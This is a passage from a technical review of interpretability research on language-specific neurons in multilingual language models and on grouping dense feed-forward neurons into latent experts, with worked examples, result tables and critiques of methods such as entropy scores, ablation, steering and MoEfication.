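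LAPE = 0.105 + 0.138 + 0.138 + 0.085 = 0.47

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Four equal rates would give ln 4 = 1.39.

Dividing by the sum discards how active the neuron is overall. A neuron with rates ten times lower than the example's, active for only 4% of French tokens, also scores 0.47, although it probably contributes little to processing French. Tang and colleagues therefore require a minimum rate in at least one language, set at the 95th percentile of all the rates in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this minimum is 0.515, so even the original example neuron would fail. They then keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, a share fixed in advance like the localizer's top 1%.

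The method selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in that version of Llama 2. Six of the languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,200 each, but English had only 836. These counts add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average.

### Switching the neurons off

Tang and colleagues then set the selected neurons to zero. In Llama 2 and several other models, this made the model worse at predicting text in the neurons' own language and usually had much less effect on the other languages. They also gave the large Llama 2 open questions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. Four of the six languages they tested scored as follows:

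| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Every language scored lowest without its own neurons, but French did almost as badly without the Spanish neurons (2.57) as without the French ones (2.50).

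One question, written in Simplified Chinese, was about a climber's feelings on the summit of Everest. Without the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered in traditional characters, inserted an English sentence, and spelled part of the mountain's name in Latin letters. It still described the excitement and gratification of standing on the summit. Tang and colleagues call this a severe loss of ability in Simplified Chinese, but the model had clearly understood the question, which suggests that it had mostly lost control of which language and script to write in.

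### Steering a model into another language

If these neurons control the output language, increasing their activation should change it. Llama 2 often answers non-English questions in English. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their usual average, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 87% to 99% for Chinese. GPT-4 also graded the content higher in five of six languages. With the Spanish neurons turned off and the Chinese ones turned on, the model answered a Spanish question about time management with sensible advice in Chinese.

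Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) extended this to 21 languages in *Language Arithmetics*. They added each neuron's average activation for the target language to its current activation instead of replacing it, which keeps more of the information about the current text. They also switched off the neurons for the source language. When they changed the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, Llama 3.1 8B answered simple questions such as "Where are you from?" in the target language 55% of the time with addition, compared with 43% with replacement. The model was easier to steer into Chinese, Korean and German than into languages that are probably rarer in its training data.

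The researchers also switched off the neurons for one language after another while the model answered English questions. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. Without the French neurons as well, it switched mainly to Russian. The model could evidently still answer, but in its next preferred language.

A second study from July 2025, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues), reports average success above 90% across a partly different set of languages. But its measure is easier to satisfy. An intervention succeeds if it makes the answer in the target language more probable relative to the same answer in the source language, even if the model would still write in the source language.

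Across six models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying the neurons for the test's own language changed average accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy on one of the reasoning tests by 3.4 to 7.2 points.

Rahmanisa and colleagues also found a result that complicates the ablation experiments. When they gave three models incomplete Indonesian sentences and set the English neurons to zero, English answers became more likely relative to Indonesian ones in 84% to 100% of cases, the opposite of the expected effect. This is probably because σ in many recent models turns moderately negative inputs into small negative numbers rather than zero. On Indonesian text, the English neurons would mostly be slightly negative, so setting them to zero raises them towards their values on English text. When the researchers instead set each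 neuron to a low value from its own range, English became more likely in only 5% to 34% of cases.

### Where the neurons lie

In the large Llama 2, which has 80 layers, language-specific neurons are concentrated at both ends. Tang and colleagues counted about 7,000 in the second layer, only about 100 per layer from the 5th to the 47th, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. They also found that the model's representations of texts with the same meaning in different languages were most similar in the middle layers. They suggest that the early layers translate each language into a shared representation and the late layers translate it back into a particular language's vocabulary.

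In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found little of this early concentration. Most of the language-specific neurons were between layers 17 and 28 of 32, with a peak at 27 and 28. They used the same entropy score, so the difference may come from the newer models' architecture or training data. They also converted each layer's representation directly into words, and the target language appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30. The late position suggests that many of these neurons help put an answer into a language. But those in layer 17 are only halfway through the model, so they may do more than choose the final word.

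### Comparing whole distributions of activity

The entropy score ignores how strongly a neuron is active. A neuron whose activation is always near 3 for French and near 1 for every other language distinguishes French perfectly, yet its rate is 100% everywhere and its entropy is as high as possible. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the whole range of a neuron's activations in two languages, using the overlap

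S(k, k′) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

Here pₖ(v) is the probability density of activation v in language k. Suppose a neuron's activation for French is evenly spread between 2 and 3 on 90% of tokens and between 0 and 1 on the rest. For Spanish, the percentages are reversed. The distributions share 10% in each range, so S = 0.2. If they were identical, S would be 1.

For each neuron, the method divides the languages into two groups to minimize the largest overlap between them. The smaller group is the neuron's language set. The neurons with the least overlap count as language neurons and may belong to one language or several. To ablate a neuron, the researchers replaced its activation with its average over the other languages, which avoids the problem with setting it to zero.

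In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the neurons for a single language did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to that language as ablating those chosen by the entropy score. Shifting random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations raised the model's loss by 0.013 nats per token, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. (When loss rises by one nat, the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by a factor of 2.7, on geometric average.) Moving activations a long way therefore doesn't alone explain the damage from ablating the selected neurons, though it may still explain the damage from ablating the localizer's units.

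Chinese had almost no neurons of its own. Of the neurons associated with Chinese, 93% were shared with other languages, most often Japanese. Ablating the 232 neurons for the Chinese-Japanese pair raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 nats in Japanese.

An entropy score found only 61 English neurons in one model, and ablating them did no measurable harm. Ablating the English neurons found by a newer method raised the loss on English by 1.47 nats. In the models studied, 63% to 72% of the newer method's English neurons have a negative average activation on English text, so a score that counts only positive activations cannot detect them. Setting these negative neurons to their average on other languages, and the target language's neurons to their usual level, made the model switch from English to the target language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the positive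 English neurons and 1% for those from the entropy score. The positive neurons worked better for switching into English.

### Language or script

A neuron active mainly for Hindi might respond to the language itself or only to Devanagari, Hindi's usual script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by converting text into Latin letters. The words and their order stay the same, so a neuron for the Hindi language should still be selected.

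In Llama 3.2 1B, the entropy score selected mostly different neurons for a language's original and romanized text. Their overlap, measured in the same way as for circuits, was usually below 0.3. The neurons for romanized text also had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. The low overlap after romanization therefore isn't just noise in the selection, and most of the neurons don't seem to depend on word order. Features extracted with sparse autoencoders showed a similar split between scripts.

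Romanized Hindi is also less familiar to a model than ordinary Hindi. But Verma and colleagues found the same separation in larger models that translate romanized text fairly well, so poor comprehension probably doesn't fully explain the separation.

The neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese also suggest that script matters, because the two languages are unrelated but both use Chinese characters. Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons in Llama 3.1, about three-quarters of each language's set, but those languages share both a script and an ancestor. Script cannot explain everything, because French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian all use Latin letters and each has neurons of its own. These neurons may respond to accents, common words or typical fragments of words.

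Such differences affect which tokens a model receives, and Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, propose that this makes neurons specialize. In three models, they calculated how much of each neuron's activity came from English, computer code, Spanish and Chinese. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity on one of the four. When they compared four groups of school and university subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons exceeded 60%, although a simple classifier could identify the subject group from the activations with over 85% accuracy. Chinese and English text use largely different tokens, while questions about biology and physics share most of theirs.

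This explanation fits the script finding, but other differences between the texts could contribute. The English text came from Wikipedia, while the Spanish and Chinese text came from a collection of translated sentences, so some "English" neurons may respond to encyclopedia articles rather than to English. A stronger test would be to train two models on the same languages, one with separate scripts and one with a common alphabet, and compare their neurons.

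Neurons selected for both original and romanized text carried more information about a language's family, grammar and sounds than neurons selected for only one script. But the single-script neurons seem to matter for the choice of output language. When Verma and colleagues set the neurons selected only for Devanagari text to their average activations on English text, the small Llama began to write fluent English.

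### A shared core and small language-specific parts

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), Cui, Sun and colleagues lesioned weights instead of neurons. They further trained six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on English, Chinese and French, and estimated each weight's importance by multiplying its value by its gradient. The weights important in all three languages formed a shared core, and those especially important in one language formed a language-specific set. In separate tests, they set the top 1% of each group to zero.

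Cui and colleagues then used each model's representations to predict brain activity in 112 people who listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Lesioning the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60%. The language-specific lesions had smaller effects. In the Mistral model, the team's example, these effects were largest when the lesioned language was the listener's own. English and French lesions affected predictions for both English and French listeners more than for Chinese listeners. The team concludes that the models have a shared backbone with embedded language-specific specializations.

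The evidence for the specializations is stronger than the evidence for the backbone. In one Qwen model, the core lesion raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave every token equal probability would score about 150,000, the size of its vocabulary. The lesioned model could no longer predict text, so the lesion may have destroyed weights that any computation needs. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing lesions that do equal damage to performance. Representations from the lesioned models still kept, on average, 40% of the correlation with brain activity, which is another reason to be careful when interpreting such correlations.

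### Chinese and English neurons in 17 models

The 17-model audit *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, whose results varied with the way of ranking neurons, also tested whether Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons form a double dissociation. The researchers used 32 sentences in each language to choose the neurons and 12 more to test them. If D(C, English) is the increase in loss on English after ablating the Chinese neurons, and E stands for the English neurons, the two selectivities are

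Chinese selectivity = D(C, Chinese) − D(C, English)

English selectivity = D(E, English) − D(E, Chinese)

When neurons were ranked by estimated influence, both selectivities were significantly positive in only five models, which therefore met the audit's standard for a double dissociation. In the other 12, only Chinese selectivity was significant. The sum of the two selectivities, called the interaction, was significantly positive in every model.

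The interaction is much weaker evidence than it sounds. In Llama 3.1 70B, the selectivities were +8.8 and −4.2 nats, which gives an interaction of +4.6. Ablating the model's "English" neurons harmed Chinese more than English, but the Chinese selectivity was large enough to keep the sum positive. Shallice's crossover requires the Chinese neurons to matter more than the English ones for Chinese, and the reverse for English. A positive interaction guarantees only that at least one of these conditions holds.

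Some of the asymmetry may reflect how well a model has learned each language. If it has learned Chinese less thoroughly than English, any damage may raise its loss more on Chinese. The audit's results fit this explanation. Chinese selectivity was between 1.0 and 3.3 in the seven Qwen models, whose developer trains them on a lot of Chinese, and between 4.6 and 9.8 in the other ten. Three of the five models with significant English selectivity were also Qwen models.

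The researchers say that the asymmetry reversed when they ranked neurons by activation size instead. But Chinese and English selectivity were then significant in the same number of models, which suggests that the asymmetry mostly disappeared. They conclude that most models contain some localizable structure for particular languages, but the language that stands out depends on how one measures a neuron's importance.

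### A processor for French or a switch for French output

A part that processes French should be needed both to understand French and to write it, whereas a switch that selects French output should be needed only for writing. The steering experiments fit a switch well, because they change the language of an answer and can leave its content intact. A switch would also explain why amplifying a language's own neurons barely affects accuracy, since the model is already using that language. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) also supports this interpretation. Steering a small set of language-related features made Hindi or Spanish the default output language when the prompt gave only a weak cue, and the paper describes the usual preference for English as a localized control circuit.

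Steering alone can't rule out a processor, though, because strongly activating the machinery that composes French sentences would also produce French. Comprehension tests are more informative because a model can choose among given answers without writing French.

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, ran such tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Accuracy on Vietnamese reading comprehension was 37% before they ablated the Vietnamese neurons chosen by the entropy score and 38% after. Ablating the English and Chinese neurons had similarly little effect on tests in those languages. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model had little Vietnamese comprehension to lose. The quality of its written answers also hardly fell, unlike in Tang and colleagues' tests of the larger Llama 2.

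Le and Li also chose neurons by tracing the model's output backwards and estimating how much each neuron had contributed to it. Ablating the Vietnamese neurons found this way reduced accuracy from 37% to 22% in Vietnamese, from 46% to 35% in English, and from 35% to 28% in Chinese. The neurons that mattered for understanding Vietnamese therefore included some that the model needs for every language, and Le and Li call them selective but not exclusive.

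The strongest evidence that these neurons help process a language comes from those selected by their whole distribution of activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating one language's neurons lowered reading comprehension in that language by an average of 4.9 percentage points and left comprehension in the other languages unchanged. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 9.4 points in the ablated language and 0.2 in the others. The neurons clearly contribute to comprehension, but the intact model scored 47% on the reading test, so ablation removed only about a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

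Another result, on mathematics problems in English, would be surprising if models processed English with their English-selective neurons. Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% of neurons most selective for English, code, Spanish or Chinese, which mainly raised the loss on the matching kind of text. They then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems in English. Compared with zeroing random neurons, zeroing the English ones changed accuracy by +1, −13 and −2 points in the three models, though differences of a few points may be chance. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points in every model. Two of the models could evidently read English problems without their most English-selective neurons, while all three relied on neurons that seemed to be specific to code.

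A third possibility is that language-specific neurons are converters rather than processors or switches. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) tested the idea that early neurons convert text from a particular language into a shared representation of meaning, and late neurons convert it back. They measured whether each neuron's contribution to the residual stream moved the stream closer to a target. The target was the average for the shared representation in layers 1 to 20 and the average for the particular language in layers 21 to 32.

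In Llama 3 8B, a sentence and its English translation normally have much more similar representations than two unrelated sentences. Zeroing the 1,000 early neurons with the highest scores for a language, 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced this difference for Japanese and Korean. The reduction was smaller for Dutch and Italian, which start out closer to English. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

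This account fits the mixed results on comprehension. Damage to the early converters would impair understanding, but many of them serve several languages, so a search for neurons specific to one language would miss them. Based on Tezuka and Inoue's overlap figures, Dutch and Italian share about 860 of their 1,000 early neurons. The late converters are more specific, and damage to them would change the language of an answer without changing its meaning.

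Late neurons that put a message into French could still count as a processor in Baars's sense, because they perform a special function, although a narrower one than processing French as a whole. But these neurons are not specific to one language. Dutch and Italian share about 675 of their 1,000 late neurons, and Japanese and Korean share about 540.

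## Latent experts in dense feed-forward layers

Researchers look for language-specific neurons by choosing a label, such as French, and finding neurons that match it. They can also start with the neurons and look for groups that tend to be active together. A *latent expert* is a group of neurons in a dense feed-forward layer that can be run or skipped together, like an expert in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a group would resemble one of Baars's organized processors more closely than a scattered set of neurons does.

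### Splitting a layer into groups

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of its neurons' output vectors vᵢ, weighted by their activations, so one can divide the neurons into groups, sum each group separately, and add the results. Skipping a group does not change the layer's output if all the neurons in it have zero activation.

Suppose a layer has eight neurons in four groups: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}. On three tokens, their activations are:

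| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

For token B, running only {5, 6} gives the layer's exact output, 2v₅ + v₆. For token A, running only {1, 2} gives 3v₁ + 2v₂ and leaves out 0.1v₇, a small error. Token C needs both {1, 2} and {7, 8}.

The choice of groups matters. With {1, 5}, {2, 6}, {3, 7} and {4, 8}, token B would need two groups and token C all four, so skipping would save much less.

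A layer of eight neurons can be divided into four pairs in 105 ways, all of which give the same output if every pair runs. The fact that a layer can be divided is therefore no evidence that it contains experts. Better evidence would be a division in which a few groups account for nearly all the activity on each token, and a router that can pick those groups without first running the whole layer.

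### MoEfication

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) looked for such a division in T5, a family of dense transformers with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. T5's activation function σ turns every negative number into zero, and few of its neurons are active at once. In the 700-million-parameter version, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive, 2.5% of neurons were active on each input on average, compared with about 50% in a model with random weights.

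They tried two ways of forming groups of 32 neurons. The first groups neurons with similar input weights wᵢ, because these neurons have similar values of wᵢ·x and so should tend to be active together. A clustering algorithm, balanced k-means, sorts the weight vectors into groups of equal size.

The second way measures joint activity directly. For each pair of neurons, it multiplies their activations on every input where both are active and adds up the products. Each sum becomes the strength of the link between those two neurons in a graph, so neurons that are often active together have strong links. A partitioning algorithm then splits the graph into groups of equal size, keeping the total strength of the links between groups as low as possible.

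The router has to predict which groups will be active. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the total activation of each group from the layer's input x, and ran the groups with the highest estimates. They also tested an ideal router, which computes every activation and then picks the best groups. This saves no computation, but it let them measure the quality of the groups separately from the quality of the predictions.

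Across the models and tasks, running 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters preserved over 95% of the original performance. Larger models needed a smaller share. The largest T5 kept nearly 98% of its performance on two of the three main tasks with 10% of its neurons, while the smallest needed 30% to 40%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested groups formed at random. These are the scores of the 700-million-parameter model when it ran 20% of the neurons:

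| Groups | Router | Film reviews | Sentence inference | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole layer) | None | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similar weights | Trained | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Active together | Trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

Random groups with a trained router keep 92% to 98% of the original performance. Using groups of neurons that tend to activate together cuts the performance loss by more than half, so these groups reflect something about the layer. But most of the main result would hold without any real groups, because so few neurons are active that a good router can cover the important ones under almost any division.

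The number of active neurons also suggests that they are far from neatly concentrated in a few groups. Each layer of this model has 4,096 neurons in 128 groups. If 2.5% of them are active, that is about 102 neurons, which would fit into four groups, but the experiment ran about 26 groups.

### Functional experts in T5

A group could be active as a block without having a function that a person would recognise. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the groups that MoEfication finds in T5 have functions. It uses 576 small classification problems of three kinds. The 529 semantic problems ask which of two senses a word has in a sentence, the 39 knowledge problems ask whether a statement about two things is true, and the eight task problems come from language benchmarks, such as judging film reviews.

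For each problem, the texts were ranked by a neuron's highest activation in each text. A neuron scored well if most of the top-ranked texts belonged to the same class, such as those that use "bank" for a riverside. The highest-scoring 1% of neurons in each layer counted as the neurons for that problem.

They then divided each layer into 16 experts with MoEfication and checked whether these neurons were concentrated in some of them. Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons. The top 1% is 32 neurons for each of the eight task problems, or 256 places in all, so an average expert would hold 16. An expert counted as functional if it held so many that chance would produce the result less than once in a thousand. The shares of experts that passed were:

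| Model and groups | Semantics | Knowledge | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the *random* groups in the trained model passed the test for semantics. The test treats the 529 problems as independent, but a neuron that distinguishes the senses of one word often does so for others too, so a few such neurons can make a random group pass. The 33.8% for MoEfication groups is therefore much weaker evidence of specialization than it looks. The result for tasks is stronger, since almost no random groups passed, but 88% of the experts still had no detectable specialization in the tasks tested.

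To test whether the experts matter, Zhang and colleagues divided each layer into 96 experts, ranked them by their scores on four task datasets, and added random noise to the activations of the highest-ranked. Disturbing 10% of the experts in the last four layers, about 3% of those in the whole model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. Disturbing more than 6% of the experts did more harm than disturbing the same number of neurons chosen by individual rank. They conclude that neurons in an expert cooperate.

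Cooperation is plausible, but the comparison did not include experts with low scores, and disturbing any group of neurons that are active together might do more harm than disturbing scattered ones. The damage also extended to five datasets not used in the ranking, so these experts seem to matter for language tasks in general, and the experiment does not show a dissociation between functions.

The team also trained a T5 model from scratch to see when the groups settle. They ranked the experts on each problem in successive snapshots of the model and correlated the rankings. The correlation for experts reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while individual neurons took until about 75%. An average over many neurons is steadier than a single neuron, but random groups of the same size also settled more slowly than the experts. The neurons that MoEfication grouped together at the end of training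 therefore seem to have had related roles from early on, while their individual roles were still changing.

### Gated layers and ExpertWeaver

Most current models have few activations of exactly zero. In their gated layers, each neuron has two sets of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and its activation is

Swish(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

Swish leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor, the gate, therefore controls how much of the second gets through. A neuron whose gate is close to zero contributes little, but skipping it still changes the output slightly.

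Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, first measured how many neurons such a model can do without. For each token, they kept only the half of the neurons with the largest absolute gate values. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 72.8 to 68.2 in Llama 3 8B and from 75.2 to 72.9 in Qwen2.5 7B.

They then formed groups without any further training. They ran each model on a little over 200 texts from more than 40 tasks, including translation, summarization and question answering, and recorded how active each neuron's gate was. To separate neurons that are active everywhere from specialized ones, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a neuron's activity across tasks divided by its mean:

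CV = s / m

For example, a neuron with average activity of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three tasks has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.08. One with 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8 has the same mean but a CV of 1.27. Zhao and colleagues count a neuron as specialized if its CV is above 0.6. By this measure, the early and late layers consist mostly of neurons that are active on every task, while the middle layers contain many specialized ones.

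Each layer gets a shared expert, which always runs, and a set of routed experts, which run only when the router selects them. If *r* is the fraction of specialized neurons, the shared expert takes up 0.7 − 0.5*r* of the layer. With *r* = 0.8, that is 30%, or about 19 of 64 equal blocks. Balanced k-means groups the remaining neurons into routed experts by their activity on the sample texts. The router scores each expert by comparing the input with the average gate weights of that expert's neurons.

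The CV determines only the size of the shared expert. Zhao and colleagues fill it with the neurons that have the highest average activity, regardless of how much that activity varies. Both neurons in the example average 1, so the specialized one is as likely to be chosen as the other. The "always-active" shared expert can therefore include neurons that are very active on a few tasks and nearly inactive on the rest.

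ExpertWeaver did better than the other methods Zhao and colleagues tested that skip or remove groups of neurons without retraining. On Llama 3 8B, the next best method scored 57.2. But it did much worse than choosing neurons one at a time:

| What the model skips | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| 50%, chosen neuron by neuron | 68.2 | 72.9 |
| 25%, chosen in groups | 60.4 | 67.0 |

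Skipping neurons in groups loses more than twice as many points as skipping them individually, even though it skips only half as much. Part of the difference arises because the router estimates a group's activity from an average, while the neuron-by-neuron method uses each neuron's actual gate value. The groups themselves probably also contribute, because if the neurons required for a token came in blocks, choosing blocks should not be so much worse than choosing individual neurons.

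Performance recovers with more training. Zhao and colleagues converted Qwen2.5 7B into a model that runs 16 of 64 experts, a quarter of each feed-forward layer, and trained it on another 200 billion tokens. It then averaged 63.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 72.5 for the original. A converted OLMo 7B, an older and weaker model, scored 58.9 after the same amount of training, close to the original's 60.8. ExpertWeaver is therefore a useful way to build an efficient model, but these results are weaker evidence that the dense model already contained experts, because 200 billion tokens of training can create specialization that the original lacked.

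### Groups that clustering creates

Balanced k-means returns the requested number of equal-sized groups, whether or not the neurons form any groups. Zhang and colleagues chose equal sizes in MoEfication to make parallel computation easier. If a layer contained one group of 300 neurons and another of 12, the algorithm would split the first and add unrelated neurons to the second.

The algorithm can also produce useful groups when the neurons have no natural groups. Suppose a layer has eight neurons whose input weights point in the eight main compass directions. All neighbouring pairs are equally far apart, so there are no natural groups. Balanced k-means with four clusters might return {N, NE}, {E, SE}, {S, SW} and {W, NW}, or equally well {NE, E}, {SE, S}, {SW, W} and {NW, N}.

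If an input points north, the active neurons are NW, N and NE. With the first set of pairs, running {N, NE} and {W, NW} gives the exact output with half the computation. The conversion succeeds even though the borders between groups are arbitrary, so a converted model's good performance can't show that its groups existed beforehand. A comparison with random groups is therefore essential.

These comparisons have had mixed results. In *LLaMA-MoE*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2024) divided the layers of Llama 2 7B in four ways and continued training each version. Random groups of equal size did best, and groups based on similar weights did so much worse that the team stopped training them after 15 billion tokens. They suggest that the other methods introduce a bias that makes it harder for the router and experts to learn together.

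The final model used the random groups and was trained on 200 billion tokens. Experts in its deeper layers still tended to process different kinds of text, and the model sent computer code and scientific papers to largely the same experts. Specialization in a converted model can therefore come from the later training, even when the experts start as random groups.

In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) grouped the neurons in a few feed-forward layers by weight similarity and ran only some of the groups during fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised average scores from 84.4 to 85.1 for BERT-Large and from 84.6 to 85.5 for GPT-2 XL, and raised Llama 30B's score on a test of general knowledge from 56.2 to 57.1. In a separate comparison on BERT-Large, random groups did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

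The two results may be compatible. In Qiu and colleagues' main experiments, fine-tuning did not change the feed-forward weights, so the groups had to be good from the start. Zhu and colleagues trained on billions of tokens, during which their random groups could adapt. They also clustered the weights uᵢ, but in a gated layer gᵢ has more influence on whether a neuron is active, so their clusters may have grouped neurons that are rarely active together.

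Other papers use different criteria to divide neurons into experts. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) clusters the gate weights gᵢ. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) sets aside the most frequently active neurons as a shared expert, then groups the remaining neurons that are among the most active on the same tokens. *LLaMA-MoE v2* (2024) divides neurons by estimated importance and also uses a shared expert.

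Some evidence suggests that different criteria produce different groups of neurons even in the same model. In one of the MoEfication tests, the router rated each group using the input weights of a single neuron picked from it at random. On sentence inference, groups based on joint activity scored 68.5, while groups based on similar weights scored only 36.4, about the same as random groups. The scores should have been similar if the two methods had found the same groups. With a trained router, however, both methods scored 87.5, so that result alone would not have revealed the difference.

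The borders between groups also depend on the texts used to draw them. Qwen's average score fell from 67.0 to 65.8 when Zhao and colleagues formed ExpertWeaver's groups from general web text instead of a mixture of tasks, and to 63.9 when they used a quarter of the tasks. If the borders were natural divisions in the model, they should not depend much on the choice of texts.

### Whether the groups match subjects

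In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) directly compared MoEfication groups with subjects. In Mistral 7B, they selected the neurons most active on a particular kind of text, such as biology or legal documents, relative to a broad mixture of text. They then divided each layer into 128 groups by weight similarity and measured how unevenly the selected neurons were distributed among the groups.

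The selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained model than in one with random weights, but they only partly matched the groups. The match was closest in the early and late layers and weakest in the middle. ExpertWeaver, by contrast, found the most specialized neurons in the middle layers. Both findings could be right, since the studies used different models and definitions of specialization. The middle layers might contain many specialized neurons whose input weights give little indication of their subject.

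Removing the selected neurons had some of the expected effects. Without the neurons for medical papers, for example, Mistral did worse on questions about anatomy and clinical knowledge. But removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on the proceedings of the European Parliament to 44% of its original level, while removing the neurons selected for those proceedings reduced it only to 78%. Both collections may contain text in several European languages, in which case the "philosophy" neurons would include some for languages other than English.

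Pochinkov and colleagues also found that pairs of text types that shared many selected neurons in the trained model often did so before training. Text types with similar vocabulary give a network similar inputs, and even neurons with random weights respond to these similarly, so overlap between related subjects is weak evidence of a learned division of labour.

Individual neurons can also specialize without having a single meaning. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained small feed-forward networks on artificial data with 25 known clusters. It measured whether each neuron's weights had aligned with one cluster, and separately what share of the neuron's squared activation came from that cluster. A neuron equally active on all the clusters would have a share of 4%. In these experiments, a neuron's weights could align with one cluster while the neuron still responded to others. In a language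 model, nobody knows the true clusters in advance, so calling a group of neurons a "biology expert" requires even more evidence.

### Secret mixtures of experts

If a layer's neurons don't fall into neat groups, something else must explain why each token needs so little of the layer. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) proposes that each input to the layer combines a few features from a long list, so the layer only has to respond to those few.

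A linear layer shows how this works. Suppose the list contains the directions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each of length 1 and all at right angles, and a token's input is x = 3f₇ + 2f₄₀. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, then

Ax = 3Af₇ + 2Af₄₀

One could build an expert for each feature. Each expert would measure how much of its feature is present and add the layer's response to that feature. For this token, the router would run experts 7 and 40 and skip the rest. With superposition, the features are only approximately at right angles, so each expert also measures a little of the other features. Boix-Adsera proves that the error stays small if these overlaps are small, and extends the result to some nonlinear layers in which the features interact in simple ways.

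The proof fails for inputs without this structure. For example, the coordinates of x might be independent random numbers from a bell curve. Boix-Adsera proves that in this case a sparse mixture with fewer active neurons than half the length of x cannot even copy its input accurately, unless it has an astronomical number of possible combinations of experts. Each active neuron responds to only one direction of x, so the active neurons miss at least half of the directions, all of which carry information.

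To test the idea, Boix-Adsera recorded the inputs and outputs of the middle feed-forward layers in three small dense models (Pythia 70M, Gemma 3 270M and Pythia 410M) on about 4 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Boix-Adsera then trained new networks to reproduce each layer's output. Some were dense layers with fewer neurons, and others were mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts plus a shared expert that always ran.

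In some comparisons on the two larger models, the mixtures matched the dense networks while using an eighth as many active neurons. For Pythia 70M, a mixture with 256 active neurons, half of them in a shared expert, reproduced 97.7% of the variance in the layer's output. Without a shared expert, the figure was 97.0%.

As a control, Boix-Adsera replaced the recorded inputs with random ones that had the same mean and the same correlations between coordinates, and used the original layer to compute the outputs. On this data, the mixtures had little or no advantage over dense networks. The sparse structure therefore depends on the inputs the layer receives in the model, and examining the weights alone would not reveal it.

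Counting only the active neurons overstates the saving, because the router has to score every expert. In the 100,000-expert mixture that imitates Pythia 70M, scoring takes about 13 million multiplications per token, compared with about 2 million to run the original 2,048-neuron layer.

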